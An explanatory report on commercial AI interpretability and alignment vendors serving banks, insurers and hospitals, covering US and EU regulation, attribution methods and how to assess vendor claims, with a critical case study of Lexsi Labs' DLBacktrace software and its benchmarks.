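# Commercial interpretability and alignment labs in regulated sectors: what they sell and how their claims can be assessed

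## What these firms sell, and why regulated customers buy it

Commercial interpretability and alignment labs are private firms that sell tools and services for explaining AI models, monitoring them in use or changing how they behave. Their customers in regulated sectors are mostly banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies, which must answer for their decisions to a regulator, a court or the person affected. Some labs are research groups with a few large clients, while others are software companies that sell subscriptions. They advertise in similar terms, such as "transparent", "explainable", "aligned" and "trustworthy", but their products differ a lot, and some are much easier for an outsider to check than others.

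### A refused loan

Suppose someone asks a bank for a car loan. The bank's model estimates a 14% chance of default from the applicant's income, existing debts, length of residence and other figures. The bank lends only when the estimate is below 10%, so it refuses the loan.

*Explainability* means giving reasons for a model's output that a person can use, such as "Your debts are high for your income", whether or not anyone examines the model's inner workings. *Interpretability* is the harder job of working out what the model computes internally and how this produces the output. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, draws much the same distinction between how a model functions (interpretability) and why it made a particular decision (explainability).

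Most explanation software works by *attribution*, which means scoring each input by how much it contributed to the result. If the model estimates an applicant's risk at 14% and the average is 6%, the software divides the eight-point difference among the inputs. It might assign five points to debts, two to a short residence and one to income. Some popular methods force the scores to add up to eight however they divide them, so a correct total is little evidence of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed. A crude check of faithfulness is to lower the debts on the application and run the model again. If the estimate hardly changes, something is wrong with the five points assigned to debts. The bank can do this in seconds, but the applicant can't because they have no access to the model.

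Now suppose the bank also uses a large language model to read bank statements and write a summary for the loan officer. The input is now thousands of words rather than a short list of figures, and some vendors look inside the model instead. One tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that engineers train to read one piece of information, such as the applicant's ethnic origin, from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model used it. Another tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that rewrites the internal activity as a few active features from a large learned set. One feature might be active on overdraft fees and another on foreign surnames, and an engineer can then check which features were active for this applicant.

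*Alignment* means making a model behave as its developers or users intend, which for the bank might mean keeping the summaries within its lending policy. Vendors use the word for anything from retraining the model to putting a filter on its output.

### The products and the money

Explanation software computes attributions for a model the customer already has and often turns them into stock phrases for refusal letters. Monitoring software records a live model's inputs and outputs, and alerts staff when the figures drift or a classifier flags an answer. A third group of firms sells replacement models, designed from the start so that a person can follow the calculation. Ramachandram and colleagues advise data scientists to prefer such models wherever performance allows, since an explanation added afterwards to an opaque model can mislead and create undue confidence. Alignment and fine-tuning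 services adjust a model to a customer's rules or tasks. In research partnerships, the vendor's scientists study a customer's model or data, hoping to find something neither side knew.

How these firms are funded affects what the public can learn about their products. Firms that sell subscriptions depend on renewals, but customers may renew because the product works or because it keeps an examiner satisfied. Some firms publish their core code for free and sell a platform around it, with hosting, access controls and support. Outsiders can then run the method, though perhaps not the version the customer relies on. The results of bespoke projects tend to stay with the client. Investor funding can sustain a firm for years before anyone has to show that customers benefit. A parent company can do the same, and can also bundle the product with other software, as may happen with Lexsi Labs, which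 belongs to a banking software company. Sales figures for a bundle are weak evidence of demand for the lab's own work.

Customers buy largely because they must vouch for models they did not build. Deloitte's *Looking inside the LLM* describes how banks usually do this. Developers verify that the model matches its design and test it, a separate team validates it, and staff monitor it for as long as it runs. A bank that buys a language model from outside cannot inspect it, which disrupts the first step. Deloitte describes banks that instead run standard data sets through the model and restrict its outputs, and warns that this may give incomplete assurance. (*Assurance* is testing, auditing or certifying an AI system for someone who relies on the result.) The validation problem is real, but Deloitte's forecast that interpretability will become a necessity is partly a sales pitch, because Deloitte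 sells advice on AI and wrote the paper with a contact at Anthropic, whose research it promotes.

### What the rules require in December 2026

Vendors often present their products as ways to comply with regulation. The rules differ in what they require, and several that vendors cite most often are not yet binding.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Reasons for a decision? | Documentation? | Proof of safety? |
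|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adverse action notice (Regulation B) | In force; two circulars on AI withdrawn | Yes | Some record-keeping | No |
| US bank guidance on model risk (SR 26-2) | Current since April 2026; not enforceable; leaves out generative AI | No | Expected | No, though it expects validation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties for credit and for life and health insurance | Start on 2 December 2027 | Only through Article 86 | Yes | Provider assesses itself |
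| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Start date passed in August 2026; little practical reach before December 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties for medical devices | Start on 2 August 2028, on top of existing device law | No | Yes | Closest of the five |

An *adverse action notice* is the statement of reasons that a US lender must give an applicant it refuses. The notice is due within 30 days of the lender receiving a complete application, and it may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored and to include every factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give a reason as brief as "length of residence."

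The commentary also offers two methods for picking the reasons, without requiring either, and they can disagree. Suppose a traditional scorecard has a pass mark of 75, and an applicant gets 30 points for income, 10 for residence and 15 for debts, for a total of 55. The first method compares these points with the averages of people who just passed, say 35, 20 and 22. The gaps are 5, 10 and 7, so the main reason is residence. The second method compares them with the averages of all applicants, say 50, 22 and 30. The gaps are then 20, 12 and 15, so the main reason is income. Both answers are accurate, and the CFPB accepts either method, along with any other that produces substantially similar results. A complex model has no fixed points per factor to compare, so someone must first calculate how much each factor contributed to the score. This creates a market for explanation software, and it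 also means that a vendor's choice of comparison group can determine which reasons the applicant reads.

The bureau had published two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions made by complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covered lenders that use AI and take the reasons they give for their decisions from the bureau's sample forms. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a Federal Register (2025) notice that describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". It gave only general reasons. It had adopted a policy of issuing guidance only where this reduces compliance burdens, and it was cutting its own enforcement. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn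 in April 2026. The regulation itself remains in force, so lenders have the same duty as before, but with less official advice and a less active federal enforcer.

A later change may matter more to vendors of fairness testing. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has excluded disparate impact claims, which allege that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. Lenders therefore have one less legal reason to pay for tests for such effects. None of the three changes Cooley lists concerns refusal notices.

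*Model risk management* is the process by which a bank or insurer validates, documents and monitors its models. US banks followed supervisory letter SR 11-7 for fifteen years, and plenty of sales material still cites it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators on 17 April as SR 26-2, replaced that letter. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It says that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so the bank's own governance must cover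 them.

The agencies suggest that for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than examining the underlying theory. A vendor can quote this in support of its interpretability tools, but a bank can follow the suggestion by benchmarking alone, without buying anything. The agencies also expect banks to validate vendors' products, even when the vendor doesn't disclose its code and data. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Attribution software seems to fit that definition, so a bank that buys it to explain one model may have to validate the software as a second model.

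In the European Union the main law is the AI Act of 2024, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Annex I covers products such as medical devices. The duties concern risk management, technical documentation, quality management and monitoring after sale, and were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "AI Omnibus", which moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. A firm that sells "AI Act compliance" to a lender in December 2026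 is therefore selling preparation for duties that do not yet apply, based on standards that are not all finished.

High-risk systems already in use when the duties start are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Outside checks will also cover only some systems. The Omnibus's list of codes for appointing independent assessors includes only biometric systems from Annex III, and suppliers of credit and insurance models will assess their own conformity. Medical devices remain under the high-risk regime, as the law firm Reed Smith points out, and EU device law already requires an outside body to assess many of them before sale. That assessment is the closest any of these rules comes to proof of safety, and an explanation tool would form at most a small part of the file.

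Article 86 of the EU AI Act is the favorite provision of vendors of explanations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it lets a person subject to a significant decision based on a high-risk Annex III system demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not list it among the delayed provisions. But the Omnibus did delay the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and the same book concludes that the right's practical reach is therefore also delayed until December 2027.

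A refused borrower may still be unable to rely on Article 86. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats it as inapplicable to credit scoring. The article gives way where other EU law already grants a right to an explanation, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The same paper lists what an explanation of a credit score could consist of, from least to most detailed: the bare fact that the bank used an AI system, the data the system used, how those data affect scores in general, how they affected this applicant's score, and a set of formulae for the whole calculation. A vendor could call a product "explainable" if it delivers any one of these. Ramachandram and colleagues make the general point that few regulations define a sufficient explanation, and that most leave open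 how to test one.

### Hsu's case for actionability

US bank supervisors have no specific guidance on model risk in generative AI. Michael Hsu's *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* proposed what they should ask for. Hsu wrote it in 2025, while SR 11-7 still applied, after serving as Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the supervisor of US national banks, from May 2021 to February 2025.

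Hsu argues that interpretability earns trust by making repair possible. When a conventional valuation model fails, a risk manager can trace the failure to a wrong position or a badly set parameter and fix it. Large language models can't be taken apart and repaired this way, and Hsu judges the science of interpreting them too new and too hard to scale. A bank also deploys the model inside a larger system with document retrieval, guardrails and other software, any of which may be at fault. Hsu therefore concludes that supervisors should stop demanding to see inside the model and instead ask whether the bank can see enough to find a fault and fix it.

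Hsu names three techniques. Chain-of-thought reasoning has the model write out intermediate steps. In prompt scaffolding, compliance staff split a task into small, fixed prompts. Hsu sketches ten for a money-laundering check, which have the model start by summarizing the transaction, then label each warning sign true or false, and finally recommend whether to file a report. If the result is wrong, a reviewer can find the prompt where the error arose and rewrite that prompt. Agentic tracing similarly records the steps of several AI systems working together. Hsu concedes that written-out reasoning may not match what the model computed, that prompt chains can be manipulated and can become brittle at scale, and that traces may be incomplete.

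The main counterargument comes from Deloitte, which argues that without interpretability, a company faced with biased loan decisions cannot tell whether the cause lies in the training data, the design or its own procedures, and cannot confirm that a fix works outside the test environment. The same difficulty appears in Hsu's own example, where a reviewer may discover that the fourth prompt produced a bad risk score and reword it. The rewording corrects that case, but the reviewer still does not know whether the model underrates the same kind of customer in other cases.

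The refused loan raises a second difficulty, because a US lender must give the actual reasons for its decision. If the model generated a plausible but false explanation, it would satisfy a reviewer and still break the rule. Hsu's standard seems right for faults that staff can see in the output and count. It is much weaker for harm spread over thousands of decisions that each look sensible, which is often how discrimination occurs. An advantage of the standard is that a bank can check from its own records whether a fault came back after a repair, whereas there is no agreed test for whether someone has understood a model.

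### Three claims that vendors merge

A vendor may claim that its explanations are faithful to the model, that they help people make better decisions, or that they make the whole system safer. Each claim needs a different test, and a product can pass one and fail the others.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model works. A tester can check this by changing an input and seeing whether the output moves as the explanation predicts, or by building a model with a known flaw and seeing whether the tool finds it. To test whether explanations help people make better decisions, a tester can give some loan officers the explanation and others only the score, then compare their decisions with what borrowers later did. Testing safety requires comparing outcomes, such as wrongful refusals, bad loans and injured patients, with and without the product.

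Ramachandram and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Han and others that gives some reason to doubt that the first claim leads to the second. Laypeople in the study based their trust on how faithful an explanation was, while domain experts relied on how well it matched what they already believed. An experienced underwriter might therefore accept "high debts" as an explanation because underwriters expect it, when the model had relied on the applicant's address. Explanations also take time. Ramachandram and colleagues give the example of a radiologist reading a stroke patient's scan, where a complete explanation could cause a harmful delay.

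Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not by itself make a model safer. A discriminatory model stays discriminatory until someone with authority reads the explanation and changes the model. A bank can also make its lending safer without any explanation, for instance by capping the size of loans that the model may approve on its own.

### What counts as evidence

The customer list is the weakest evidence. A logo on a website shows that some part of a large organization signed an agreement, possibly for a short trial, but not that anyone uses the product or that it works. Case studies are better because they usually contain a number that readers can question. But the vendor chooses which customers to feature, the customer approves the text, and readers can't tell from a before-and-after figure how much of the difference is due to the product rather than to other changes in the same months.

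A reader assessing a firm's own benchmarks can first look for the *baseline*, the simpler or cheaper method that the product must beat to show a benefit. For a credit model, the baseline might be a plain scorecard. For a probe, it might be a keyword search or asking a language model the question directly. The reader can then check who or what graded the results. Many firms use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades or classifies text, because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge may miss the same kinds of errors that the model it grades makes, so its grades are stronger evidence when the firm has compared some of them with human grades.

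The third is the measure, and a common one is *AUROC*, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If 10 borrowers defaulted and 90 repaid, there are 900 possible pairs, and a model that gives the defaulter the higher risk in 720 of them has an AUROC of 0.8. A tool that looks for rare events can have a high AUROC even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose 10 letters in 10,000 contain a false reason, and a monitor catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Its AUROC is above 0.9, but staff must read about 500 correct letters to find the nine with false reasons.

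Public code and papers are the best evidence a firm can produce by itself, because outsiders can repeat the work. They show that a method gave certain results on certain data, but the product on sale may differ from the published method, and the customer's data will almost certainly differ from the data used to test it.

Customers are best placed to run the most important test, which is to check a product on their own cases against their own outcomes. US guidance calls for large banks to do roughly this with vendors' models, but customers seldom publish the results. A customer that has chosen and paid for a product also has some reason to find that it works, which is why the same guidance calls for objective experts with enough independence and standing to force a change.

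Tests by outsiders avoid that conflict. They are strongest on faithfulness, which a researcher can study with a public data set and a copy of the software. They are weaker on the other two claims, because outsiders rarely get to watch real loan officers or count harms. Access usually depends on the vendor's consent, so the firms that agree to a test may well be those that expect to do well.

A vendor's liability for false claims is also evidence that its claims are accurate. A vendor has a reason to get its error rate right if it has promised to pay when the rate turns out higher than advertised, or if a state attorney general can pursue it for a false figure. The size of the promised payment suggests how confident the firm is, but it doesn't show how the model works, and a firm can set its fees to cover occasional payouts, as insurers of AI systems do. Without such a promise, most of the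 risk stays with the buyer. Under the US guidance, each bank remains responsible for managing the risks of the models it uses, including those it buys.

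## Lexsi Labs: an alignment lab owned by a banking software company

Lexsi Labs grew out of Arya.ai, a Mumbai company that sells AI to banks and insurers. In 2024 Aurionpro, an Indian banking software company, agreed to buy a stake of up to 67% in Arya.ai for about $16.5 million. If that sum was for the full 67%, Arya.ai was worth about $25 million. In 2025 Arya.ai opened "alignment labs" in Paris and Mumbai under its explainability brand, AryaXAI, and later renamed them Lexsi Labs. Lexsi Labs now also lists a London location. Aurionpro agreed to the price before the labs existed, so it is not evidence of demand for their research.

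### Free tools and a paid platform

Lexsi Labs says on its home page that its mission is to build "Safe Superintelligence" and that its strategy is to publish all the core components of its platform as open source. The paid product, Lexsi.ai, packages those components as a service that customers can run in the cloud or on their own servers. It adds dashboards, audit logs, tools for attacking a model to find weaknesses, and "policy packs", which turn a customer's written rules into limits on what the model may do. The firm says customers get faster development, lower training costs and fewer kinds of failure. The page's text gives no figures for these claims and names no bank or insurer that uses the platform.

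The free components are much easier to assess. They include DLBacktrace, which explains the outputs of neural networks, and xai_evals, which grades explanations. Anyone can download both. DLBacktrace has a custom licence rather than a standard open-source one, so a bank's lawyers would need to read it before the bank built anything on the code. Good results for DLBacktrace would be little evidence that the policy packs or the audit logs work, because they do different jobs.

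### How DLBacktrace divides up a decision

*DLBacktrace* (Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues, 2024) presents the attribution software of the same name as a way to trace a model's output back to its inputs. All five authors worked for AryaXAI, and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu co-founded Arya.ai.

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and a fixed number called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. An input's *contribution* to a unit is the input multiplied by its weight.

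To explain a decision, the software runs the model on one case, such as a loan application, and records every contribution. It then gives the output a starting amount of "relevance" and works backward. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs, and a unit that feeds several others adds up the shares it gets from them. The explanation is the final relevance scores of the original inputs, such as income and debts.

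The paper splits the rule for dividing relevance into several equations. For an ordinary unit in the default mode, they reduce to two lines:

T = (sum of positive contributions) + (size of the sum of negative contributions) + (size of the bias)

input's share = (unit's relevance) × (size of the input's contribution) ÷ T

Suppose a unit raises the estimated risk of default. The applicant's debts contribute +3, a long residence contributes −1, there is no bias, and the unit has a relevance of 1. T is then 3 + 1 = 4, so debts get 0.75 and residence gets 0.25, which add up to the unit's relevance of 1. With a bias of 1, T would be 5 and the shares would be 0.6 and 0.2. The remaining 0.2 goes to the bias and drops out of the explanation.

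T must use the sizes of the contributions and ignore their signs. With the signs left in, T would be 3 − 1 = 2, and the same equations would give shares of 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to 2, twice the unit's relevance. Anyone rebuilding the method from the paper should check that the shares add up to the unit's relevance.

The equations also set some shares to zero when the activation function has reached one of its limits. For instance, they drop the positive contributions when the function is at its lower limit. The paper attributes any loss of relevance to the bias, but the printed equations also lose relevance here because they don't reassign the dropped share to other inputs.

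### An older family of methods

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) also works backward through a network and divides relevance at each unit. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, which is called the conservation principle. A group at Fraunhofer HHI in Berlin introduced LRP in 2015 with colleagues from TU Berlin and the University of Oslo, according to the institute's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*.

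Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation*, written for a free software package, gives a general formula that covers several versions of LRP. In the simplest version, an input's share is the unit's relevance times the input's contribution, divided by the plain sum of all contributions and the bias. In the example, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2, so debts get 1.5 and residence gets −0.5. These also add up to 1, but the minus sign shows that a long residence counted in the applicant's favor.

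DLBacktrace's default mode does not show that fact. It gives residence a score of +0.25, the same as if residence had raised the risk by 1. On ordinary layers, the default mode never turns positive relevance into negative relevance, so its scores show how much each input mattered but not in which direction. A lender that took every high score as a reason for refusal could tell applicants they were refused for something that had helped them.

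The firm's approach, DLBacktrace, has one advantage over basic LRP: its scores stay stable when contributions almost cancel out. If the contributions are +3 and −2.9, basic LRP divides each by their sum, 0.1, and gives scores of 30 and −29, which are hard to use. Other versions of LRP reduce the problem by adding a small number to the divisor or by changing how much the positive weights count. DLBacktrace ignores the signs, divides by the total of 5.9, and gives 0.51 and 0.49, but these scores don't show that the two inputs pulled in opposite directions.

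DLBacktrace also has a contrastive mode, which keeps two scores for each unit, one for influences that support the output and one for influences that oppose it. Sankarapu and colleagues recommend it for finding the inputs that count against a prediction. Lenders usually need that information, so they probably should not rely on the default mode. The published results for loans and images have a single "Backtrace" row and do not compare the two modes.

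Language models need further rules because their attention layers score how well words match one another and use the scores to blend information between them. The paper's rule for these layers multiplies the incoming relevance by the layer's values and matching scores. With single numbers in place of the usual matrices, a relevance of 1, a value of 2 and a matching score of 3 give 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. The published algorithm has no step that brings this back to 1, although the software may have one.

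DLBacktrace is thus closely related to LRP, but it uses a different divisor and treats signs differently. Sankarapu and colleagues mention LRP in their review of earlier work, and cite a version built for attention layers, but they did not include any form of LRP in their benchmark. That comparison would have been the most informative, because it would show whether the firm's changes help. It would also have been easy to run, because the firm already uses Captum, a free library from Facebook that includes LRP, in xai_evals.

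A patent on an existing method may give a company a reason to develop its own. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, the page for another free package, LXT, states that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use. A published benchmark would normally count as scientific use, so the patent does not explain why LRP is missing from the comparison.

### What a lender could do with the scores

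Sankarapu and colleagues list three advantages of DLBacktrace over rival methods: it needs no comparison data, it needs no second model to approximate the first, and it gives the same scores every time. Repeatable scores are useful for record-keeping. LIME, a popular rival, uses random samples, so it can give different reasons for the same decision on different runs, which would be hard to explain to an examiner. But repeatable scores can still be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

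The lack of comparison data can be a problem when a lender needs reasons for a refusal. The scorecard described earlier gave a refused applicant 30 points for income, 10 for residence and 15 for debts, 20 short of the pass mark of 75. If a single unit simply added up these points, DLBacktrace would give income 55% of the relevance, debts 27% and residence 18%. Those percentages show how the applicant earned 55 points, but the applicant needs to know where the other 20 were lost. Both methods in the CFPB's commentary identify this by comparing the applicant with other people. Compared with people who had just passed, the applicant fell furthest behind on residence, which DLBacktrace ranks last. A lender could also run the software on successful applicants and compare the results, but it would then have to choose a comparison group.

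The firm calls DLBacktrace "model-agnostic", meaning that it works with many kinds of neural network. It needs the model's weights, so a bank can't use it on a language model rented from a company that keeps the weights secret. It also doesn't cover decision-tree models, which are common in lending. xai_evals offers only LIME and SHAP, another popular method, for those models. Sankarapu and colleagues themselves note that organizations in finance and healthcare often prefer regression and decision trees to neural networks. The market for DLBacktrace in credit scoring is therefore narrower than "model-agnostic" suggests.

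According to the download page for Lexsi Labs' DLBacktrace software, the first version took between 250 and 30,000 seconds (more than eight hours) to explain the output of a language model with three billion parameters. The second version takes 12 to 18 seconds on the same graphics card. This makes the tool practical for reviewing individual decisions, but it has no bearing on whether the explanations are faithful.

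### The firm's own benchmark

Sankarapu and colleagues tested DLBacktrace on loans, images and text. The table gives the main results.

| Data | Measure | DLBacktrace | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, 1,024 loans | MPRT (lower is better) | 0.562 | SHAP 0.684; LIME 0.933 |
| Lending Club, 1,024 loans | Complexity (lower is better) | 2.201 | SHAP 1.234; LIME 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.199 | 0.009 to 0.018 |
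| CIFAR-10, 500 images | Max sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.617 | 154 to 1,070 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | 0.199 | 0.249 to 0.253 |
| SST-2, movie reviews | Delta AUC (higher is better) | 15.3, fourth of seven | Integrated Gradients 53.5 |

The loan test is the most relevant to the firm's customers. The researchers trained a four-layer network on public data from Lending Club, a US online lender, to predict whether borrowers would repay. It was right 89% of the time. DLBacktrace did better than both of the methods it was compared with on MPRT, a measure discussed below, and worse than SHAP on complexity.

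Complexity here means how widely an explanation spreads credit across the inputs. If the score is the usual entropy measure with natural logarithms, SHAP's 1.234 is equivalent to dividing the credit equally among about three inputs, and DLBacktrace's 2.201 is equivalent to dividing it among about nine. DLBacktrace's explanation may be more accurate if the network did use nine inputs, but a refusal letter should name only the principal reasons, and a list of nine is harder to cut down.

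The researchers used perturbation tests for images and text but reported none for loans. One such test would be the earlier check of lowering the debts on an application and running the model again.

DLBacktrace clearly beat four rivals on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as horses and trucks. The rivals were Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and two simpler gradient-based methods. For faithfulness correlation, a tester changes parts of an image and checks whether those with high scores affect the output most. Pixel flipping alters the highest-scoring pixels and measures how much of the model's confidence is left. Max sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the tester makes slight random changes to the image.

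Three things weaken this result. The winning correlation of 0.199 is still low, as the scores accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the output changes. The competing methods' max sensitivity results included infinite values, which the researchers left out of the averages. Infinite values often come from dividing by a number close to zero, so the enormous gap on this measure may be partly an artifact of the calculation. The model was also poor, classifying 75.85% of test images correctly, while networks of this type commonly exceed 90% on CIFAR-10. The methods may rank differently on a more accurate model.

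On text, DLBacktrace did much worse. The researchers used BERT, an older language model, to classify sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. They then replaced words with a blank marker, starting with either the words the explanation ranked lowest or those it ranked highest. In "This movie is fantastic", a good explanation should rank "fantastic" first. Replacing the other words should then leave the model fairly confident, while replacing "fantastic" should reduce its confidence quickly. Delta AUC is the difference between the two results, added up over all the replacements. DLBacktrace scored 15.3, while Integrated Gradients, a 2017 method that adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one, scored 53.5.

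The paper concludes that DLBacktrace "performs better in terms of robustness and accuracy across various model types". Its tables support that only for one weak image classifier. The loan results are mixed, and on text the method ranks in the middle of the methods tested. The text result matters most to banks and insurers that want to explain language models, but the conclusion doesn't mention it. The software has changed since then, and the download page lists "critical fixes" for BERT and other language models. The current version may do better on text, but the firm would have to repeat the test to show it.

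### A mislabelled test

The paper expands MPRT as "Maximal Perturbation Robustness Test" and defines it as how far one can alter an input before the explanation changes significantly. That definition doesn't fit the results table. Higher scores should be better under it, since they would mean more robust explanations, but the table marks lower scores as better. The table also gives a separate score for each of the network's four layers, which would make little sense for a test that alters only the input.

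MPRT almost certainly stands for the *model parameter randomisation test*, which comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues. The tester replaces a trained model's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and compares the new explanations with the original ones. Randomising all of a credit model's weights erases what it learned about credit. If the software still gives the same reasons for a refusal, those reasons cannot depend on that learning. Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods for images failed the test. Their heat maps looked convincing mainly because they traced the edges of objects, and the maps hardly changed when the model's upper layers were randomised.

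On this reading, lower scores are better because they mean the explanation changed more when the researchers scrambled a layer. If the scores are correlations, as is common, LIME's 0.933 means its explanations hardly changed. DLBacktrace's 0.562 is the best of the three, but its explanations were still fairly similar to the originals. The result is therefore slightly favorable to the firm, but it is unrelated to the robustness that the paper claims. Noise can also lower the score, because a noisy explanation changes easily whatever happens to the model.

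The randomisation test matters particularly for DLBacktrace because of how the method treats positive and negative values. Sankarapu and colleagues cite *When Explanations Lie*, in which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf studied methods that pass relevance backward through a network. Nearly all of these methods, including LRP, gave explanations that did not depend on the weights in the later layers. Part of the reason is that when each step only divides up positive amounts, the differences between starting points fade, so after many layers the explanation for "refuse" can look almost the same as the explanation for "approve". DLBacktrace's default mode also divides up only positive amounts on ordinary layers, so it may have the same weakness. The effect grows with depth, but the firm reported the randomisation test only for a four-layer network, so a test on a deep network, such as a language model,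 would be far more informative.

### A library that grades its owner's method

*xai_evals* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) presents the firm's library for generating and grading explanations. The library covers DLBacktrace, SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and other methods. The home page recommends it to companies choosing an explanation method "for regulators, auditors, and customers". The firm sells a platform that contains one of these methods and also supplies the tool for ranking them. This conflict of interest would matter less if outsiders could easily check the grading. They can use the public code to do so, but the paper is a poor guide to it because several of the paper's formulas don't match its own results.

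For example, the formula for the faithfulness of explanations of tabular data, such as loan applications, multiplies the size of each input's attribution by the size of the change in output when that input changes, then averages the products. The score can't be negative, but in the paper's one worked example, which uses SHAP on the classic iris flower data set, it is −0.568. The code must be calculating something else, perhaps a correlation. The printed formula would be a bad measure anyway, because multiplying every attribution by ten would raise the score tenfold without making the explanation any better.

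"Monotonicity" has a more serious problem. According to the text, it checks whether attributions move in the same direction as the model's output, but the formula omits the output and only counts how often two neighboring inputs have attributions with the same sign. A method that gives every input a positive attribution gets the maximum score. DLBacktrace's default mode produces no negative attributions on ordinary layers, so the formula would favor the firm's own method whether or not its explanations were right.

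MPRT appears here too, this time as "Mean Pixelwise Robustness" and credited to Adebayo and colleagues. The formula averages how much the model's output changes when a tester alters each pixel. It does not use the explanation, so every explanation method would get the same score for the same model and image. The paper also describes a smoothed version of MPRT, citing a 2024 paper whose title gives the correct name, "model parameter randomisation test". The firm has thus published two different wrong names for a standard test.

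These mistakes may be in the write-up rather than the software. For images, the library takes its measures from Quantus, an established academic toolkit, which probably calculates them correctly. But a bank's validation team needs documents that match the code, and this paper would not pass that check. The only scores in the paper are for SHAP on the iris data, so it contains no comparison of explanation methods. Seth and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their experiments showed the library is effective at comparing them.

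### The alignment research

The lab's alignment papers are more careful. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that developers should build models to be interpretable from the start, so that auditors, certifiers and insurers can examine how they work. They propose dividing models into separate parts that an auditor can inspect one at a time, and keeping permanent logs that link each output to the parts that produced it. A regulator could then check whether a model's decision rules comply with discrimination law. They report no experiments, and they concede that the necessary tools, training and institutions do not yet exist at scale.

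Sengupta and colleagues also warn against "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny. In an audit, such accounts could create false confidence that a model is safe. To guard against this, they favor tests that intervene in the model, such as activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. If copying one component's activity changes a refusal into an approval, that component helped cause the decision. The researchers admit that such methods need a lot of expert labor and do not yet scale to the largest models.

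Their warning applies to the firm's own product, DLBacktrace. They credit it with giving the same answer every time and needing no comparison point, but say it remains hard to tell real insight from "plausible storytelling". This assessment is fairer than the one in the DLBacktrace paper, which has two of the same authors. It is hard to reconcile with the home page, where the firm says that calculating relevance directly from a model's weights and inputs ensures "consistency and faithfulness". The calculation does make the scores consistent, but faithfulness has to be tested, and in the firm's own test on text, DLBacktrace ranked behind three other methods.

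The other papers that Lexsi Labs lists include one on using interpretability to shrink medical imaging models, one on making a model permanently forget information, and one on changing a few of a model's weights so that it refuses certain requests. The last two are alignment work in the sense used here.

The lab has also released two models for tables of data, Orion-MSP and Orion-BiX, and a library called TabTune for adapting such models to a customer's needs. A model of this type uses a table of past cases with known outcomes to predict the outcome of a new case, without separate training for each task. A bank, for example, could use its past loans to assess a new applicant. The firm says Orion-MSP beats the best rival models on multiple data sets. But greater accuracy does not make a model more transparent, and a large neural network is much harder to understand than a scorecard. A bank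 that replaced its scorecard with one of these models would have more need for explanation software, which the firm also supplies.

### Tests by outsiders

No one outside the firm appears to have published a test of DLBacktrace. The code is public, so the most likely reason is a lack of interest. The repository, Lexsi Labs' *DLBacktrace* (2024), had 20 stars (bookmarks from users who like a project) in January 2026, more than a year after its release. Popular explanation libraries have thousands. It also had no open issues, which probably means that few people were using it, since a young project with this many features would normally have some. Customers of the paid platform may have run tests without publishing them.

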